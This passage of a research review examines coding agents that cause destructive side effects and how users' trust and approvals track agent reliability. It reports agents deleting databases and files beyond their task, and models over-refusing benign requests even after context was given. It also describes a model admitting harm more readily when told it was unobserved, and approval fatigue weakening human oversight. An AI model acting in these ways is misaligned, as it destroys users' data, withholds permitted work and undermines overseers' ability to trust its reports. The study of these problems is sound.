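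Mythos 5 was also inconsistent when later questioned about its conduct. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. This is a reason to discount the "confessions" in the Replit and PocketOS accidents. An agent's statement that it panicked or guessed is a plausible explanation, but it may have little to do with what caused the deletion.

### The cost of caution

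An agent could avoid destructive actions by refusing every task, so Anthropic's test counts giving up unnecessarily as a failure. Mythos Preview gave up too early in 0.5% of runs and did something destructive in 0.3%. The destructive actions still matter more. If repairing the damage takes ten hours and redoing an abandoned task takes ten minutes, the destructive runs account for about 97% of the lost time.

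Over-caution is more visible in other tests. When Anthropic examined the conversations in which Mythos Preview strayed furthest from the company's guidelines, the more common problem was refusing low-risk requests. The model declined, for example, to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and to discuss published research on viruses. It usually kept refusing after the user explained the context. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but turned away more legitimate ones.

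These refusals concern the request itself, not damage done while carrying it out, so they don't prove that avoiding side effects makes an agent less useful. OpenHands's record suggests that it doesn't have to. But every scenario in OverEager-Bench has a safe way to finish the task, so an agent could be careful with little loss of usefulness. Real tasks don't always have a safe option. For example, an agent that has to restore a crashed service may need to restart a shared server, in which case both restarting it and waiting will harm somebody.

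When an agent asks for approval, the user has to do the work of checking its actions. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply itself, such as a reply by text message. This is reasonable for deleting a database, which people seldom do, but it would be intolerable for every edit to a file. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one action in 5,000 is harmful. The user will approve harmless actions for about 25 days before a harmful one appears, and will probably have stopped reading the prompts by then. If the agent asked only about permanent deletions, say twice a day, and the harmful action was one of them, one prompt in 50 would be for a harmful action.

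A delay takes less of the user's attention than a prompt. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Railway's website also collects proposed changes in one list, which a person can review before they take effect. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane's database disappeared on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopened.

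Removing an agent's access to the live database altogether also prevents it from repairing the database. Replit planned a mode in which users can discuss plans with the agent but the agent can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a true code freeze, since users have to leave that mode to get any work done.

### What would settle the question

A better experiment would run every current model in every major harness on the same tasks and vary the permissions separately. For example, each combination could run once with full access and no confirmation prompts, once with confirmation prompts before destructive commands, and once with access only to a test copy. The researchers would record what the agent attempted, what the permissions blocked, what was recoverable afterwards, and whether the agent finished the task. Reviewers should not know which model or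 harness produced each run.

This would take many more runs than Qu and colleagues made. Six models, four harnesses and three permission settings give 72 combinations. The researchers would need about 430 runs of each, or 31,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each, or 166,000 in total. Differences of that size matter once companies run agents millions of times.

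A smaller experiment could explain why OpenHands did so well. Researchers could copy its instructions into Claude Code without changing Claude Code's tools or permissions. If Sonnet 4.6 then overstepped far less often, the advantage would come mostly from the wording, which another model might not follow. If the rate hardly changed, OpenHands's tools or the way it runs them would be the more likely explanation.

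Whether side effects depend more on the model or on its permissions probably varies with the kind of action. When the job does not require access to something, as with PocketOS's live database, removing the access protects it however careless the model is. But someone who asks an agent to clean up a folder has to let it delete files there, and that permission covers the passwords in .env.old as well as the temporary file. Whether the agent deletes the passwords then depends on the model's judgment, and the user needs a backup to recover them.

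## Whether people's trust follows reliability

A user who lets an agent delete files relies on the agent's judgment, which the user can't inspect. Most people decide how closely to watch an agent based on how it has behaved so far. They leave it alone while it does what they expect and look more closely after it surprises them. This works reasonably well at giving an agent about as much supervision as it needs when mistakes are common and easy to see, but a user can work with an agent for months without encountering a rare side effect.

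### Trust, reliance and good will

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) brought together research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the effort of setting a machine up.

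Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See give examples of people trusting machines too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

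Lee and See add that trust should be specific to particular functions and situations. Someone might sensibly trust a coding agent to repair a test but not to clean up a folder, which was OpenHands's weak point in Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance in a different way. She argues that trusting people means depending on their good will, while relying on them may only mean depending on their habits. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust, as when they have to buy food from a shop where somebody has poisoned the goods.

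On this account, a reliability score measures how far users can rely on an agent, in the way Kant's neighbours relied on him. An agent probably has no good will to depend on. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions of its own, though it reflects its designers' purposes and people readily attribute motives to machines that talk. A user who feels betrayed by an agent may have more reason to blame the company that sold it.

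Another part of Baier's account applies to agents whether or not they have good will. She analyses trust as one person entrusting another with something valuable and some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because nobody put him in charge of the decor. His decision closely resembles an overeager action. But Baier would be grateful to a stranger in a library who shoved her out of the way of falling books, although she had trusted strangers there to do much less. The stranger had no time to ask and protected something she obviously valued. An agent that deletes an old password file while tidying a folder can rarely justify it on those grounds.

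Unlike routine errors, side effects therefore mainly make users less willing to give an agent discretion, which is much of what makes an agent useful. If an agent often fails to fix a test, its user learns to check its fixes. But if it deletes something outside its task, the user can no longer assume that it will touch only what it should, and checking the finished task won't reveal the next such mistake.

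Lee and See's definition leaves out harm to other people, because it concerns only the goals of the person doing the trusting.

### How people respond to side effects and errors

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes how Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed people about side effects and trust in 2021. They recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a screening questionnaire and invited 300 of them to take two surveys. One survey was about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes and brakes harshly at stop signs. Each survey produced 183 valid responses.

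Respondents were willing to tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted the system to minimise them. Most were also willing to give feedback and to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route that avoided the bumps. Respondents chose from three levels of trust: low if they did not trust the system to be capable, medium if their trust would suffer unless it adapted over time, and high if their trust was unaffected. The researchers concluded that trust declines if a system fails to reduce its side effects over time.

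This suggests that consistency alone doesn't earn trust. A car that brakes harshly at every stop sign is predictable, but its passengers expect it to learn. However, the respondents were judging imagined machines, and people may not act as they say they would. The side effects were also mild, frequent and obvious to the user, whereas a passenger may never find out that a car's software has been sharing their location.

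People can also lose trust too easily. Saisubramanian cites a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans at the task.

People's trust in a technology seems to depend more on how well they think it performs than on their mood. Stanford News (2020) reports on experiments in which MacDonald and Liao altered people's moods and had them use a simulated smart speaker. The researchers expected sad people to be more suspicious and happy people more trusting, but the results were less simple, and a repeat with more participants confirmed them. The biggest influence on trust was how well people thought the technology performed.

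That opinion can be wrong because users judge only what they notice or hear about, and a deleted file may go unnoticed for months. Lee and See also describe research where people responded more slowly to an alarm system after false alarms, but gossip that understated their rate counteracted this. Other people's reports can therefore correct a user's limited experience or make it more misleading.

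### When reliance outruns reliability

Usage records show how people behave with real coding agents, which a survey about imagined machines cannot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who began using Claude Code after mid-September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

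Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and it may work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little help against a deletion that takes less than a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

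The rise in automatic approval doesn't prove that individual users came to trust the agent more. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users whom the agent has probably served well, and some of those who lost data may have stopped using it. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

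Manual approval is weaker protection than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, an attentive user should approve even more than 97%, so the figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. The protection depends on whether users refuse the harmful commands.

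Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

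The company was making a case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. People protecting their own work would probably refuse more often. The decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

The results also indicate that a person would add little to the classifier. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 it let through (about 5%). The two safeguards tended to miss the same commands, and using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

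Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may choose different modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

People may skip approvals for reasons other than trust. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of these users were presumably confident in the agent, while others may have been tired of clicking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Default settings also affect how many actions people approve. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started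 in auto mode unless the user has chosen another setting. The share of actions that no person approves can therefore rise even if trust in the agent stays the same.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time. It draws on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and knows about the current situation, so the operator is unprepared to help when something unusual happens. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's approvals could train agents to produce confident plans that are easy to skim.

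One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it may be ordinary fatigue that a break would relieve.

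People who trust automation can still supervise it carefully. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low.

### What a user can learn from experience

Even a user who never tires and checks every result may misjudge a rare side effect. Suppose an agent's jobs have the following outcomes, valued in arbitrary points.

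| Outcome | Share of jobs | Value to the user | Contribution per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 95% | +10 | +9.5 |
| Harmless failure | 4.5% | −5 | −0.225 |
| Destroys something important | 0.5% | −2,000 | −10 |

On average, the user loses about 0.7 points per job and would be better off not using the agent. But the chance of seeing no disaster in 100 jobs is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Users who see no disaster gain about 930 points on average and seem to have good reason to delegate more. The other 39% lose about 1,600 points on average. The two groups may disagree strongly about the same agent, although they differ only in luck.

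After a hundred jobs, a user can estimate the agent's success rate to within about four percentage points and may learn which tasks it handles badly, but will still know little about how often it causes disasters. Delegation stops being worthwhile if the agent destroys something on more than about one job in 216. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower than that, the user would need to see around 650 jobs without a disaster. At ten jobs a week, that would take more than a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

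Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an agent never destroys anything and that it destroys something on 0.5% of jobs. After 100 jobs without a disaster, the user should be only 62% confident that the agent is harmless. Unnoticed damage makes the record even less informative. If users discover only half of the disasters, 78% of those with the destructive agent will see none in 100 jobs.

Judging by visible mistakes can also lead people to choose the wrong agent. Imagine a second agent that succeeds on 90% of jobs, fails harmlessly on 10% and never destroys anything. It is worth 8.5 points per job, far more than the first. But it fails about ten times in 100 jobs, while the first agent usually fails about five. Most people who try both will see no disaster from either and will prefer the first agent, even though it can destroy things.

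Owners learn more from experience when side effects follow a pattern, because they can then learn from a single accident what to keep away from the agent. They can learn the same thing without the loss from a near miss, such as when the agent asks to delete something unrelated to the task.

For side effects without a visible pattern, users can pool their experience. A thousand users with 100 jobs each would see about 500 disasters, so a company that collects reports could estimate the rate well, even though most of its customers have never seen one. But the company also needs a reason to act on the reports. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers gave more priority to risks that threatened performance, adoption or clients' needs. Nineteen raised concerns about inaccuracy, and eight about agents breaking the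 policies set for them. The interviews cover only one company, and a count of who mentioned a risk doesn't measure how seriously they took it. Still, developers who respond to customers will mostly fix visible errors if those are what customers mostly react to.

A user can also make the disaster rate matter less. If a backup reduces the loss in a disaster from 2,000 points to 50, the first agent is worth about 9 points per job. The user can then delegate to it without knowing how often it destroys things.

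### What would settle the question

The existing evidence doesn't connect people's attitudes to their behaviour. The 2021 survey covered side effects but recorded only stated views. Anthropic's usage data show how people behaved, but don't link this to the mistakes each person had seen. A better study would vary routine errors and side effects separately, and measure both trust and reliance.

For example, researchers could have participants use an agent for 50 jobs on files that they are paid to keep intact. The agent would fail harmlessly on 2% of jobs for half the participants and on 10% for the rest. It would also destroy a file for some participants in each half. The researchers would have to plant this accident, because if it occurred naturally on 0.5% of jobs, only about 22% of participants would encounter one in 50 jobs. They would also vary whether participants notice the loss immediately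 or learn of it only at the end, because Saisubramanian and colleagues identify observability as one of the main ways in which side effects differ.

The researchers would then ask participants how much they trusted the agent and give them more jobs to delegate. They would record which jobs participants handed over, whether they refused a planted dangerous command, and whether they made a backup first. Backups are relevant because Avižienis and colleagues measure trust by how little someone has done to cope with failures. If people reported less trust after an accident but delegated just as much, they would probably be relying on the agent for convenience. If they stopped delegating clean-up jobs but continued to delegate repairs, their trust would be specific in the way Lee and See recommend.

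Another group could see the agent's accident rate among thousands of earlier users before starting. If these participants made backups and refused the dangerous command more often than the others, users could learn from published accident rates some of what they can't learn from their own experience. If they behaved no differently, building the protection into the harness would be safer than relying on users to act on the figures.
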